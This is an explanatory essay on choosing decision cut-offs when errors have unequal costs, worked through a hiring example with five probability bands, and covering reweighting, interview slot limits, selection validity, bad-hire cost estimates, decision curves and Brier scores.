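Adding a constant to one row changes the cut-off, because each row holds the losses for one action. If an agency charges 0.5 for every applicant the firm interviews, both entries for accepting go up by 0.5 and the cut-off rises from 0.10 to 0.15. If a job board instead charges the firm 0.5 for every applicant, the cut-off stays at 0.10, because the firm pays the fee whether it accepts or rejects.

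### Counting the same benefit twice

The zeros in the reduced table make it easy to count the same profit twice. In the German credit example, the bank loses 5 on a default and earns 1 from a repaid loan. It can enter that profit either as a gain (−1 for lending to a good customer) or as a missed opportunity (1 for refusing one), but not as both. The cut-off is 5/6, or 0.833, in either version.

A bank that enters both the −1 and the 1 counts one profit twice. The difference becomes 2 and the cut-off falls to 5/7, or 0.714. The bank will then lend to a customer with a 0.75 probability of repaying, even though such loans lose 0.5 each on average.

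An employer can do the same with an avoided loss. Suppose it enters 5 for a bad hire and also −5 for rejecting someone who would have been a bad hire, reasoning that the recruiter saved the firm that much. The cut-off for a job offer then rises from 0.833 to 0.909 (10/11). Nobody in the five-band example has a probability that high, so the firm would reject everyone, including the 80 people in the top band.

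Elkan recommends recording benefits instead of costs and measuring each one from the firm's position before the decision. Refusing a loan then has a benefit of 0 whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the firm can't count the lost profit twice.

### The five bands at both stages

With a cut-off of 0.10 at the CV screen, the firm interviews the 400 people in the top three bands. Of these, 222 are unsuitable, and the firm misses 22 suitable people in the other two bands, so its total loss is 222 + 22 × 9 = 420. The table gives the total loss for every possible cut-off between bands.

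| Bands accepted | CV screen (1 to 9) | Job offer (5 to 1) | Job offer (10 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 200 | **200** |
| 0.90 only | 1,160 | **168** | 208 |
| 0.55 and above | 620 | 372 | 682 |
| 0.20 and above | **420** | 1,132 | 2,242 |
| 0.05 and above | 520 | 2,072 | 4,132 |
| All | 800 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

A cut-off of 0.5 is too high for the CV screen and too low for the job offer. At the CV screen it raises the loss from 420 to 620, because the firm turns away 40 suitable people in the 0.20 band to avoid 160 wasted interviews. At the job offer it raises the loss from 168 to 372, because the firm hires 54 unsuitable people in the 0.55 band. Hiring nobody would give a smaller loss of 200.

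The 320 people with a probability of 0.20 or 0.55 should therefore get an interview, but they should get an offer only if the interview turns up strong evidence in their favour. Someone at 0.55 would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4.1 to reach the cut-off for an offer, and someone at 0.20 would need a ratio of 20.

When errors have unequal costs, good decisions can look bad to anyone who only counts errors. More than half of the people the firm interviews are unsuitable, and at the offer stage it turns away 128 of the 200 suitable applicants. A manager who judged recruiters by the share of interviewees who prove suitable would push them to raise the cut-off. The firm would then lose more by missing good applicants than it saved on interviews.

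If a bad hire costs 10 times as much as a lost applicant, the cut-off is 0.909 and the model no longer helps. Hiring the top band has a loss of 208, against 200 for hiring nobody. The model is as accurate as before, but all its probabilities are now below the cut-off, so the firm would hire nobody. If the cost ratio is below 3/97, or about 1/32, the firm should interview even the bottom band. The model can improve decisions only when the cost ratio is between about 1/32 and 9.

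Two sources of evidence can also be equally useful at one stage but not at the other. At the CV screen, the work test from the earlier examples and the model both gave a total loss of 420. For a job offer, the test is useless on its own because an applicant who passes has a probability of only 0.43. The model reduces the firm's loss by 32 compared with hiring nobody.

### Losses that differ from person to person

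So far every applicant has had the same cost matrix. But a bad hire may do more damage in a senior post than in a junior one, and some suitable people are harder to replace than others. The rule still works if the firm puts the losses for each applicant into the formula, which gives each applicant a separate cut-off.

Elkan puts figures on his example of the bank and the card payment. If the payment is for x dollars, approving it earns 2% of x when it is legitimate and loses all of x when it is fraudulent. Refusing costs $20 if the payment is legitimate and gains $20 if it is fraudulent, since it may prevent further fraud. The bank should approve when the probability that the payment is legitimate is at least

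(x + 20) / (1.02x + 40)

The cut-off is about 0.60 for a payment of $10, 0.85 for $100 and 0.96 for $1,000. If a payment has a 0.90 probability of being legitimate, the bank should approve it at $100 and refuse it at $1,000.

The bank knows x when it decides, but an employer doesn't know how much damage a particular bad hire would do. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, a notice of his work with Bianca Zadrozny, Elkan (2001) points out that in many fields costs vary between cases, as probabilities do, so the decision-maker has to estimate both.

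Performance also varies by degree, which is lost when applicants are classed only as suitable or unsuitable. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give each case its own number, the benefit of one action minus the benefit of the other. The sign shows which action is right, and the size is the regret from choosing the wrong one. For an employer, the number would be how much better off the firm is accepting the applicant than rejecting her, and the firm should accept when the expected value is zero or higher. The cut-off formula covers the special case where the number has only two possible values, c_FN for a suitable applicant and −c_FP for an unsuitable one.

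Kang and Mussmann then compared models' error rates with the share of the total possible regret those errors caused. A model that flags toxic online comments had an error rate of 5.3% but incurred only 1.8% of the possible regret, since most of its errors were on comments that had also divided the human raters. For a model predicting high blood pressure, the figures were 21.7% and 14.8%.

An employer would probably find something similar, since many hiring mistakes must involve applicants close to the standard. But the toxicity result depends on assuming that an error matters little when raters disagree. That seems fair for a borderline comment, but it is less safe for a job applicant, whose interviewers may disagree because she could turn out very well or very badly.

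### When there are too few places

The cut-off of 0.10 sends 400 people to interview. Suppose the firm has only 200 interview slots. To see who should get them, take the expected loss of rejecting an applicant and subtract the expected loss of accepting her:

p × c_FN − (1−p) × c_FP = (c_FP + c_FN) × (p − cut-off)

At the CV screen, the firm gains 10 × (p − 0.10) by accepting a candidate. This is 8.0 for someone in the top band, 4.5 in the second, 1.0 in the third and negative in the bottom two. The firm should give its 200 interview slots to the top two bands. Its loss then rises from 420 to 620, because it doesn't interview 200 people in the third band, each of whom would have reduced the loss by 1.0.

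One more slot would go to someone in the third band and reduce the loss by 1.0. Economists call this reduction the shadow price of a slot. It is measured in wasted interviews and already allows for the risk that the extra interview will be wasted. So if a 201st interview requires overtime, the firm should run it as long as the overtime premium is less than the cost of one ordinary wasted interview. The shadow price depends on the number of slots. It would be 4.5 with 199 slots and zero with 400 or more.

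The firm can get the same result by adding 2 to the cost of every interview in its cost matrix, whoever the applicant is. The cut-off then rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and exactly the top two bands pass. This helps a large firm whose recruiters work separately, because each can apply the higher cut-off without seeing the other applicants.

If everyone has the same cost matrix, the expected gain from an interview always rises with p. A firm with too few slots can then work down a list ranked by any score that puts applicants in the same order as p, even if the score isn't a probability. If the losses differ between applicants, the firm has to rank them by expected gain instead. Suppose a wasted interview always means a loss of 1, and there is one slot left for two applicants. The first has a p of 0.40, and the firm would lose 9 by wrongly rejecting her. The second has a p of 0.30 but a rare skill,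 so the firm would lose 18 by wrongly rejecting her. The expected gain is 3.0 from interviewing the first and 4.7 from interviewing the second, so the second should get the slot.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, prove that ranking by expected payoff is also best when the number of places is uncertain, for instance because some interviewers may be ill. Earlier places on the list are more likely to be available, so swapping two people to put the one with the lower expected payoff first can never raise the expected total. They also argue that an ordinary model is badly suited to this task, because its training gives as much weight to people who have no chance of a place as to those near the top. Models they trained to rank the top of the list well produced higher expected profits on a wide variety of datasets.

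Their proof assumes that the firm fills every place, but a ranking alone doesn't show when to stop hiring. Suppose the firm has 100 vacancies, and a bad hire costs five times as much as a lost applicant. The top band fills 80 of the vacancies. Filling the other 20 from the 0.55 band adds an expected loss of 1.7 per person and brings the total to 202, which is slightly worse than hiring nobody. The firm should leave the 20 posts empty unless an empty post costs it more than 1.7. To decide this, it needs to know how likely applicants are to be good hires.

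A firm short of places can add more or get a better model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares these two options for public programmes that screen people in need. It proves that adding places brings far more benefit when a programme has very few places relative to the number of people it is meant to find. Records on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers also showed larger gains from more screening than from better prediction.

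The same holds for the five bands when slots are very scarce. With 20 slots, all for people in the top band, a perfect model would save the firm only 20, because 18 of the 20 people are already suitable. Three more slots would save 24. With 200 slots, a perfect model would save more than extra slots would. It would remove the whole loss of 620, while any number of extra slots would save at most 200.

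### Moving the cut-off or reweighting the data

A firm that trains its own model can build the costs into the training data instead of moving the cut-off. Standard methods aim for as few errors as possible, which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5. Elkan proves how to change the data so that a cut-off of 0.5, or any other given value p₀, has the same effect as the desired cut-off p*. The firm multiplies the number of unsuitable people in its records by

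p*/(1−p*) × (1−p₀)/p₀

When p₀ is 0.5, this is the cost ratio. For the CV screen, the firm would give each unsuitable person a weight of one ninth, so 800 of them would count as about 89. The 0.20 band then holds 40 suitable people and the equivalent of 17.8 unsuitable ones. The weighted share of suitable people is 0.69, so the band passes a cut-off of 0.5. In the 0.05 band the weighted share is 0.32, so that band still fails.

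The theorem works because giving unsuitable people a weight of 1/9 multiplies everyone's odds of suitability by 9. The firm can apply the weight directly if its software allows weights, or it can delete or duplicate records. Either way, it must keep the same mix of unsuitable people in the data.

In the five-band example, moving the cut-off and reweighting lead to the same decisions. They can differ when a model learns from limited data or can express only simple patterns. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, prove that moving the cut-off is the best method, given enough data, if the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. A model that can only draw a straight line between the two groups usually isn't flexible enough. The best line then depends on the costs and may change direction as the cost ratio changes. Reweighting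 can turn the line, while moving the cut-off only shifts it sideways.

They tested this with linear models on records of 1,000 loan applicants at a German bank, where the profit or loss differed from loan to loan. Moving the cut-off earned an average of 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant, and reweighting earned 19.8. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain, although a test that compared the methods applicant by applicant favoured reweighting. On two smaller datasets, each with fewer than 800 cases, using the costs in training brought little benefit.

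Flexible models have given the opposite result. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating a missed case as 99 times as important as a false alarm. They trained one set of networks with that weight, and trained the other without it and adjusted its probabilities afterwards. The second set's loss was about 7% lower, even on the weighted measure used to train the first set. This advantage was smaller for the final diagnoses than for the probabilities, and it disappeared for two of the four lung and heart conditions they studied.

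Their explanation is that a heavy weight leaves a model with less to gain from learning to tell images apart. With a weight of 99, the best output is 0.96 for an image with a 0.2 probability of pneumonia and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.5. Because the best outputs are so close over much of the probability range, training does little to reward distinguishing between such images.

These results are compatible because Dmochowski and colleagues recommend reweighting for models too simple to represent the truth, and neural networks are far more flexible than straight lines. But reweighting doesn't reliably help even simple models. Kang and Mussmann tried several ways of using costs in training, on text, images and health records, and found mixed benefits or none.

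Reweighting also has the practical drawback that the model's outputs are no longer probabilities of suitability. Applicants in the 0.20 band now get 0.69. If someone later applies the cut-off of 0.10 to these outputs, they count the costs twice. Even the bottom band gets 0.22, so the firm would interview everyone and its loss would be 800 instead of 420. The same mistake at the job offer stage would lead the firm to hire nobody.

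Dividing out the weights should recover the original probabilities, but whether it does depends on how the firm changed the data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested a correction of this kind on models built from decision trees. The correction repaired the probabilities when the researchers had deleted records from the larger group, but failed when they had used SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial members of the smaller group, because artificial cases change what the group looks like as well as its size. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict medical risks, describes earlier simulations in which resampling left the probabilities wrong and had no benefit that moving the cut-off could not also provide.

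Despite his theorem, Elkan advises training on the data as they are and applying the cut-off afterwards. This seems the right starting point for most employers, because they can use one model for both the CV screen and the job offer, and only have to recalculate the cut-off if the costs change. A firm with a simple model, plenty of data and stable costs could also try reweighting, and keep it if it lowers the total loss on past applicants left out of the training data.

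The comparison has to use the firm's own costs, which much of the research on this question does not do. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, ran 45 prediction tasks, 30 of them on artificial data, and chose each cut-off to maximise F1, a common score that combines the share of accepted cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that the model finds. Moving the cut-off away from 0.5 raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and also using SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rarer class, brought the gain to 0.076. The results varied widely between types of model, and results on a well-known card-fraud dataset were misleading about both methods.

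F1 does not account for what each error costs. In the five-band example, it is highest, at 0.69, when the firm accepts the top two bands. A firm that chose its cut-off by F1 would therefore accept the same 200 people at both stages. Its loss would be 620 instead of 420 at the CV screen, and 372 instead of 168 at the job offer.

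## Where do the cost figures come from, and what if they are uncertain?

The cost ratios of 1/9 for an interview and 5 for a job offer are invented. A real employer has to find its own ratios, which won't be in its accounts. Personnel psychologists have been estimating the value of better selection since the 1930s, and an employer can use their methods to get some of the numbers. The rest have to come from studies of bad hires and staff turnover, or from the managers who make the decisions.

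### Putting a money value on selection

In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that show what share of a firm's hires will succeed. To use them, a firm needs the base rate (the share of applicants who are suitable), the share of applicants it hires, and the validity of its selection method, which is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. If 20% of applicants are suitable and the firm hires the 20% with the best scores, using a method with a validity of 0.4, about 38% of its hires will be suitable, compared with 20% if it hired at random.

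The tables sort people into successes and failures and leave money out. A software manual, *Utility Analysis Methods for Personnel Selection* (2026), therefore lists them as a classification method, separately from a later formula that gives an answer in money. Hubert Brogden proposed that formula in 1949, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser developed it further:

gain = number hired × years they stay × validity × SD of performance in money × mean standardised score of those hired − cost of testing

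Here, the standard deviation (SD) measures how much the yearly value of people's work varies from one person to the next. A standardised score is the number of SDs by which someone scores above the average applicant. With a validity of 0.4, a person who scores one SD above average on the test will, on average, perform 0.4 SDs above average in the job. Multiplying that 0.4 by the SD in money gives the expected extra value of their work per year.

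For example, a firm might hire 10 people for one year using a test whose validity is 0.4. The standard deviation (SD) of yearly job performance, measured in money, is 20,000. The firm hires roughly the top 38% of applicants, whose test scores average 1.0 SD above the mean for all applicants. Their work is worth 10 × 1 × 0.4 × 20,000 × 1.0 = 80,000 more than that of 10 average applicants. If the testing costs 20,000, the gain is 60,000.

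The same formula gives very large figures for larger firms. *Continuous and monetary utility* gives an example in which a firm spends 75,000 on selecting 100 people who stay for three years, and its net gain is 7,274,000. But the formula compares the test with hiring at random, which few firms do. If the firm with 10 vacancies already had a free method with a validity of 0.3, the new test would raise validity by only 0.1, and that increase would be worth 20,000, the same amount the test costs.

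### The disputed standard deviation

The money SD is the hardest number to find, because few jobs produce something with a price on it. In 1979 Frank Schmidt and colleagues asked supervisors to estimate the yearly value of an average worker and of one who was better than 85% of the others. If performance follows a bell curve, those two workers are about one SD apart. A common shortcut is 40% of salary, so the SD of 20,000 would fit a job that pays 50,000. In another method, supervisors estimate how many superior workers would be worth as much as a given number of average ones.

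These methods give different estimates. Johnston found that the 40% rule and the comparison with superior workers produced similar figures, both higher than those from Schmidt's procedure and a modified version of it. Johnston's data also didn't support the assumption of a bell curve, and Johnston wanted more research before the methods were widely used. In *Direct Estimates of SDy and the Implications for Utility Analysis*, Becker and Huselid (1992) calculated the SD from field data instead of asking supervisors, and showed that unreliable measurements can bias this approach too.

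A firm that only wants to know whether a test is worth buying can often ignore the dispute. In the example, the test pays for itself if the SD is above 5,000, which is 10% of a 50,000 salary.

The SD matters even less for the cut-off. Assume that the suitable applicants are the best 20% and that performance follows a bell curve. The average suitable applicant is then 0.56 SDs above the standard and the average unsuitable one is 1.19 SDs below it. If the firm's alternative is always someone who just meets the standard, a wrong rejection costs 0.56 SDs and a wrong acceptance costs 1.19. The cost ratio is about 2.1 and the cut-off 0.68, whatever an SD is worth. (The true ratio is probably lower, because unsuitable people who get close to an offer tend to be better than the average unsuitable applicant.)

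The SD affects the ratio again when the firm adds a cost that doesn't depend on performance. Adding 10,000 for replacing a bad hire raises the ratio to 3.0 if the SD is 20,000, and to 3.9 if it is 10,000.

### How well selection methods predict performance

For two decades, the usual source of validity figures was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare its figures with their own revised estimates, most of which are lower. The last column gives the value that validity should exceed in about 90% of settings.

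| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical data, scored by what predicted performance before | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

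Much of the change comes from a statistical correction. When a firm hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores lie close together, so scores correlate less strongly with performance among employees than they would among all applicants. Researchers raise the correlation to adjust for this. They took the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants before hiring, but about 80% of all the studies tested current employees. Firms had hired most of these employees on other grounds, so their scores were nearly as spread out as applicants' scores, and the adjustment was far too large.

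In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran argue that the correction is also appropriate for studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues accept that it can matter there. But they calculate that the firm would need to have hired no more than about 10% of its applicants, using something that correlated above 0.70 with the test, and they find it implausible that the typical study met these conditions. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they support the correction wherever researchers have the information it requires. Their position seems sounder, because a large upward adjustment should require evidence that the problem it adjusts for was present.

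Another objection concerns how the studies measure performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023) questions whether supervisors' ratings are a good measure, and argues that low correlations with them miss how ability helps people acquire job knowledge. If so, the low validity of ability tests is partly due to the ratings. An employer who defines "suitable" by supervisors' ratings has the same problem.

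*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) uses newer data and lowers the estimated validity of ability tests again, to 0.22. For the firm with 10 vacancies, the gain from such a test would be 82,000 at the 1998 estimate, 42,000 at the revised estimate and 24,000 at the newest.

Validity also varies widely between settings. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of values run from 0.18 to 0.66, so the same firm could gain anywhere from 16,000 to 112,000. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a risk-averse employer might prefer biographical data, which have lower validity on average but higher validity at the low end of the range. A firm that only wants to minimise expected loss should use the average, because the gain is proportional to validity.

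The five-band example assumes a more accurate selection method than these figures support. In the example, 69% of the top 200 applicants are suitable, which would require a validity of about 0.85 under the assumptions of the Taylor–Russell tables. Sackett and colleagues get only 0.61 from a combination of six methods. With a structured interview alone and a base rate of 20%, hardly anyone would reach the cut-off of 0.833 for a job offer. Even if half the candidates were suitable, only about 2% would reach it, or about 10% with all six methods. An employer who believes that a bad hire costs five times as much as a lost applicant therefore needs several sources of evidence and a candidate pool that earlier stages have already improved.

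In 2023, Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for enough evidence on methods such as automatically scored essays and video interviews to tell whether automated assessments predict better.

### What a bad hire costs

The best-known figure for the cost of a bad hire is an average of $14,900, from CareerBuilder's *Nearly Three in Four Employers Affected by a Bad Hire* (2017). Hiring managers and personnel staff gave their own estimates in an online survey commissioned by CareerBuilder, which sells recruitment services. They also differed in what they meant by a bad hire. About half thought of someone whose work was poor, and about half of someone with a negative attitude.

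Other CareerBuilder surveys gave different figures. The company's *75% Of Employers Have Hired the Wrong Person* put the average cost of a bad hire at nearly $17,000. UPI (2012) reported that 41% of employers said a bad hire had cost them more than $25,000, but in CareerBuilder's *3 in 4 Small Business Employers Have Hired the Wrong Person*, 37% of small firms put the cost between $1,000 and $5,000. *What does it cost an employer when they make a bad hire* (2025), from the job board College Recruiter, calls the headline averages "mostly useless for real decisions", which is fair, since they combine very different jobs.

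Some popular figures for the cost of a bad hire are attributed to the US Department of Labor. HR Exchange Network's *What's the Real Cost of a Bad Hire?* cites the department for an estimate of 30% of first-year earnings, while American Society of Employers' *What is the Real Cost of A Bad Hire?* cites it for a figure of up to $240,000. A departmental study behind the 30% is hard to find, and a firm shouldn't base a cost matrix on either number.

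The evidence on the cost of replacing a worker is better. Bahn and Sanchez Cumming (2020), in *Improving U.S. labor standards and the quality of jobs*, collected 31 case studies, in which the cost averaged 39.6% of a year's pay. The median was lower, at 23.5%, because a few expensive jobs raise the average. The figures ranged from 2% to almost 150%, partly because the jobs differed and partly because researchers counted different costs. Counting indirect losses, such as paperwork errors and lost customers, raised the cost of replacing a supermarket cashier from $736 to $1,550.

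Most studies of the cost of staff turnover can't show whether departures reduce a firm's output or poor results make people leave. To address this, Kuhn and Yu (2019), in *How Costly is Turnover?*, used daily sales from 118 menswear shops run by one Chinese firm, where staff had to give two weeks' notice. If sales fall after someone gives notice, the fall can't be the reason they decided to leave. One departure cost the firm about 63 days' wages, and nearly two-thirds of the lost output came before the person left.

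Besides the cost of a replacement, a firm that makes a bad hire loses the value of the work the person should have done, and sometimes loses customers, other staff or a lawsuit. In a job that pays 50,000, someone who performs one SD below the standard for half a year costs 10,000 in poor work. Replacing them at the median rate costs 11,750, which brings the total to 21,750. If they stay for two years before being replaced, the total is 51,750. How soon a firm notices its mistakes can therefore matter more than what it pays to recruit. In the menswear shops, replacing people was so cheap that the firm would have gained if everyone more than 2.3% less productive than average had left voluntarily.

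Harm to colleagues can be large as well. A Harvard Business School paper estimated that avoiding a "toxic" worker saves a firm $12,489, while a worker in the top 1% adds $5,303 (reported in Harvard Gazette, 2015). The first figure is about 2.4 times the second, but this compares two extremes, and most unsuitable applicants are just not very good at the job.

### Wrong rejections, and whose losses count

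The 2017 CareerBuilder survey also put the average cost of losing a good worker at $29,600, twice the figure for a bad hire. This figure is the wrong one to use for the cost of a wrong rejection, because an employee who leaves takes away experience that an applicant doesn't yet have.

A wrong rejection costs the firm the difference in value between the applicant and whoever gets the job instead, plus the cost of any delay. If 200 suitable people apply for 10 posts, rejecting one of them may cost almost nothing. If the post needs a rare skill, a wrong rejection may cost more than a bad hire.

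Firms probably underestimate this cost because they don't see it. Managers complain about bad hires, but the firm rarely learns how well the good applicants it rejected did elsewhere. In the five-band example, a firm that makes offers only to the top band will find out about its 8 bad hires, but not about the 128 suitable people it turned away. Recruiters who hear only about bad hires have a reason to raise the cut-off after each one, but none to lower it.

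A rejected applicant also bears much of the loss, in wages and in time spent looking for another job. People disagree about whether the firm's cost matrix should include this loss. In Savage's theory, the decision-maker's own preferences determine the losses, so a firm that cares only about profit can leave the applicant out without being inconsistent. Defenders of leaving the applicant out can add that when the number of posts is fixed, rejecting one applicant means hiring another, so the applicants' gains and losses largely cancel.

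This second argument fails when the number of acceptances isn't fixed. A bank that refuses a sound borrower doesn't have to lend to someone else instead, and a judge who jails one defendant doesn't free another as a result. In the bail case, leaving out the defendant's loss would omit most of the harm of a wrong detention. The case for including the applicant's loss is weaker for a private employer with posts to fill, though it gets stronger if the firm is willing to leave posts empty.

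If missing the job costs a suitable applicant four times what the wrong rejection costs the firm, including the applicant's loss raises the cost of a wrong rejection from 1 to 5. The cut-off for an offer falls from 0.833 to 0.5, and the firm hires 200 people instead of 80. But a firm that counts applicants' losses has to count them in every cell of the matrix. Unsuitable applicants also lose wages when they are rejected, which lowers the cut-off further, but a bad match hurts the person hired, which raises it. In the 2017 survey, 66% of workers said they had taken a job that turned out to be a bad fit, and half of them had left within six months.

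The people affected may also disagree about how bad each error is. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give the example of prostate cancer patients who all want to survive but differ over how bad living with the side effects of treatment would be. Using a single cost ratio for all of them overrides some patients' preferences.

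Decision theory can't determine whose losses count, but a firm can calculate the cut-off both ways and see who is affected. In the example, the dispute affects only the 120 people in the 0.55 band.

### Asking for the ratio, or inferring it

Since published figures are so poor, a firm may do better to ask its managers for the cost ratio. For the CV screen, it can ask how many wasted interviews the managers would accept to avoid missing one suitable applicant. If the answer is nine, the cost ratio is 1/9 and the cut-off is 0.10.

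Managers may mistakenly report how many interviews the firm currently wastes for each suitable person it finds. With a cut-off of 0.10, the firm in the example wastes 222 interviews and finds 178 suitable people, or about 1.2 wasted interviews per suitable person. Using this average would raise the cut-off to about 0.45 and exclude the whole 0.20 band. The average is the wrong figure because the ratio should describe the least promising applicant still worth interviewing, whereas the average includes many applicants who are far more promising.

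The answer also depends on whether the question is about a suitable applicant or a good hire. If only one in three suitable interviewees takes a job with the firm, someone who says a good hire is worth 27 wasted interviews may agree with the manager who said a suitable applicant is worth nine.

Asking for a third comparison is a useful check. In the example, the ratios for the two stages together imply that a bad hire is as bad as 45 wasted interviews. A manager who finds that absurd has to change one of the ratios.

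Experts can seldom give an exact ratio, as Flores and colleagues note from earlier research, but they can often give plausible limits, which may be enough to make the decision. If a manager is sure only that the ratio is between 4 and 19, the cut-off is between 0.05 and 0.20. The firm should interview the same top three bands wherever the cut-off falls in that range.

A firm can infer the cost ratio from its past decisions instead of asking hypothetical questions. If it has regularly interviewed people with a probability of 0.20 and rejected people with a probability of 0.05, it has acted as if the ratio were between 1/19 and 1/4. This method assumes that the recruiters knew the probabilities. If they wrongly thought that graduates of a certain college were rarely any good, the firm would wrongly infer from its record that interviewing those graduates was unusually costly.

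A shortage of interview places distorts the record of past decisions in a similar way. A firm with only 200 interview slots would have rejected applicants in the 0.20 band however low it thought the cost of a wasted interview was. A firm that adopts a decision rule because it is unhappy with its past decisions also has little reason to infer the costs from those decisions.

Even carefully considered standards can differ. Doctors often prescribe the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer when a woman's risk is above a threshold. Flores and colleagues list thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Under the cut-off formula, these thresholds imply that failing to treat a woman who will get cancer is about 59, 49 or 32 times as bad as treating one who won't.

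### Net benefit and decision curves

A firm that knows the cost ratio only roughly can test how much its decision depends on it. Net benefit is a convenient measure for this:

net benefit = (right acceptances − cost ratio × wrong acceptances) / number of applicants

In the job offer example, the firm hires the 80 people in the top band, of whom 72 are suitable and 8 are not. With a cost ratio of 5, the net benefit is (72 − 5 × 8)/1,000 = 0.032 per applicant. This is as good as hiring 32 suitable people and no unsuitable ones. The net benefit falls to zero at a cost ratio of 9, since 9 × 8 = 72.

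A decision curve shows the net benefit across a range of cost ratios. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in medicine in 2006. The table gives some points on the curves for the five-band model, for the work test from the earlier examples, and for accepting everyone. Accepting nobody always has a net benefit of 0.

| Cost ratio | Cut-off | Five-band model | Accept if test passed | Accept everyone |
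|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.111 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.076 | −0.060 | −0.600 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.032 | −1.020 | −3.800 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | −1.980 | −7.000 |

The firm needs to consider only the cost ratios it finds plausible. If it thinks a bad hire costs between two and eight times as much as a lost applicant, the model beats the test at every ratio in that range, and the best way to use the model is always to hire only the top band. More research into the cost of a bad hire would then be a waste of money.

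When the decision depends on the cost ratio, the firm should average the costs before calculating the cut-off. Suppose a lost applicant costs 1 and a bad hire costs either 2 or 14, with equal probability. The average cost of a bad hire is 8, so the cut-off is 8/9, or 0.889. Averaging the two cut-offs, 0.667 and 0.933, would instead give 0.80, and the firm would hire an applicant with a 0.85 probability of being a good hire. Hiring her has an expected loss of 0.15 × 8 = 1.2, while rejecting her has an expected loss of 0.85.

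### Averaging regret over many cost ratios

A firm may have to choose a model before it knows which jobs it will use the model for, and so before it knows the costs of errors. It then needs a measure that covers many cost ratios at once, such as the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the model's probability that an applicant is suitable and the outcome, which is 1 if the applicant is suitable and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

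The squared differences measure regret. To see this, scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. The cost of a wrong acceptance is then equal to the cut-off t, and the cost of a wrong rejection is 1 − t. Now let every cut-off from 0 to 1 be equally likely. An unsuitable applicant with a probability of p gets accepted whenever t is at or below p, at a cost of t each time, which averages p²/2. A suitable applicant with the same probability gets rejected whenever t is above p, at a cost of 1 − t, which averages (1−p)²/2. Each result is half the squared difference, so the Brier score is twice the average regret. (Flores and colleagues state the two as equal in their main theorem, but the proof in their appendix has the factor of two. It makes no difference when comparing models.)

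The five-band model has a Brier score of 0.090. Predicting the base rate of 0.20 for everyone would score 0.160, so the model cuts average regret by about 44%.

This average includes cost ratios that no employer would consider, which can make a useful test look bad. Flores and colleagues repeated a simulation used by earlier critics of the Brier score, in which 20% of patients had a disease. Predicting that nobody had the disease scored 0.20, while a highly sensitive test scored 0.41, which is much worse. But at a cut-off of 5%, the test had the highest net benefit of all the options, and predicting that nobody had the disease had none.

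One solution is to average the regret only over a plausible range. This requires two Brier scores. The first uses the probabilities, with any below the range raised to its lower limit and any above it lowered to its upper limit. The second uses the true outcomes in place of the probabilities, adjusted in the same way. The average regret is the first score minus the second, divided by twice the width of the range.

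For a job offer with a cost ratio between 3 and 9, the cut-off is between 0.75 and 0.90. Over that range, the five-band model's average regret is 0.029, compared with 0.035 for hiring nobody. This is a 17% reduction, much smaller than the 44% reduction over all cut-offs, because the model is better at identifying people to interview than people to hire.

Limiting the range of thresholds can also change which model scores best. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer, using tamoxifen thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which they had tuned to a threshold of 2%, had the worst (highest) ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. Within the limited range, it had the best score, about 18% lower than theirs.

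A firm that uses one model at several stages needs a separate range for each stage, because the limited score does not count errors that stay outside its range. For example, a model could give everyone in the bottom band a probability of 0.50 without affecting its score for job offers, and the firm would then interview all 400 people in that band.

Both versions are for choosing a model, and they also assume that the firm will know the right cut-off by the time it decides. A firm that still doesn't know its costs when it has to make an offer should average the costs, as described above.

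### What accuracy and AUC assume about costs

Researchers seldom measure models in these ways. Flores and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability), and CHIL (health). Among the papers with models that sort cases into two classes, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy, the share of decisions that are right. At CHIL, 78.8% reported the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Fewer than 15% reported a Brier score. People checked only a handful of the papers, so these percentages are approximate, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

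Accuracy counts both errors equally, which is appropriate only if they cost the same. In the five-band example, interviewing the top three bands is the best decision at the CV screen, but it is correct for only 75.6% of applicants, while rejecting everyone is correct for 80%.

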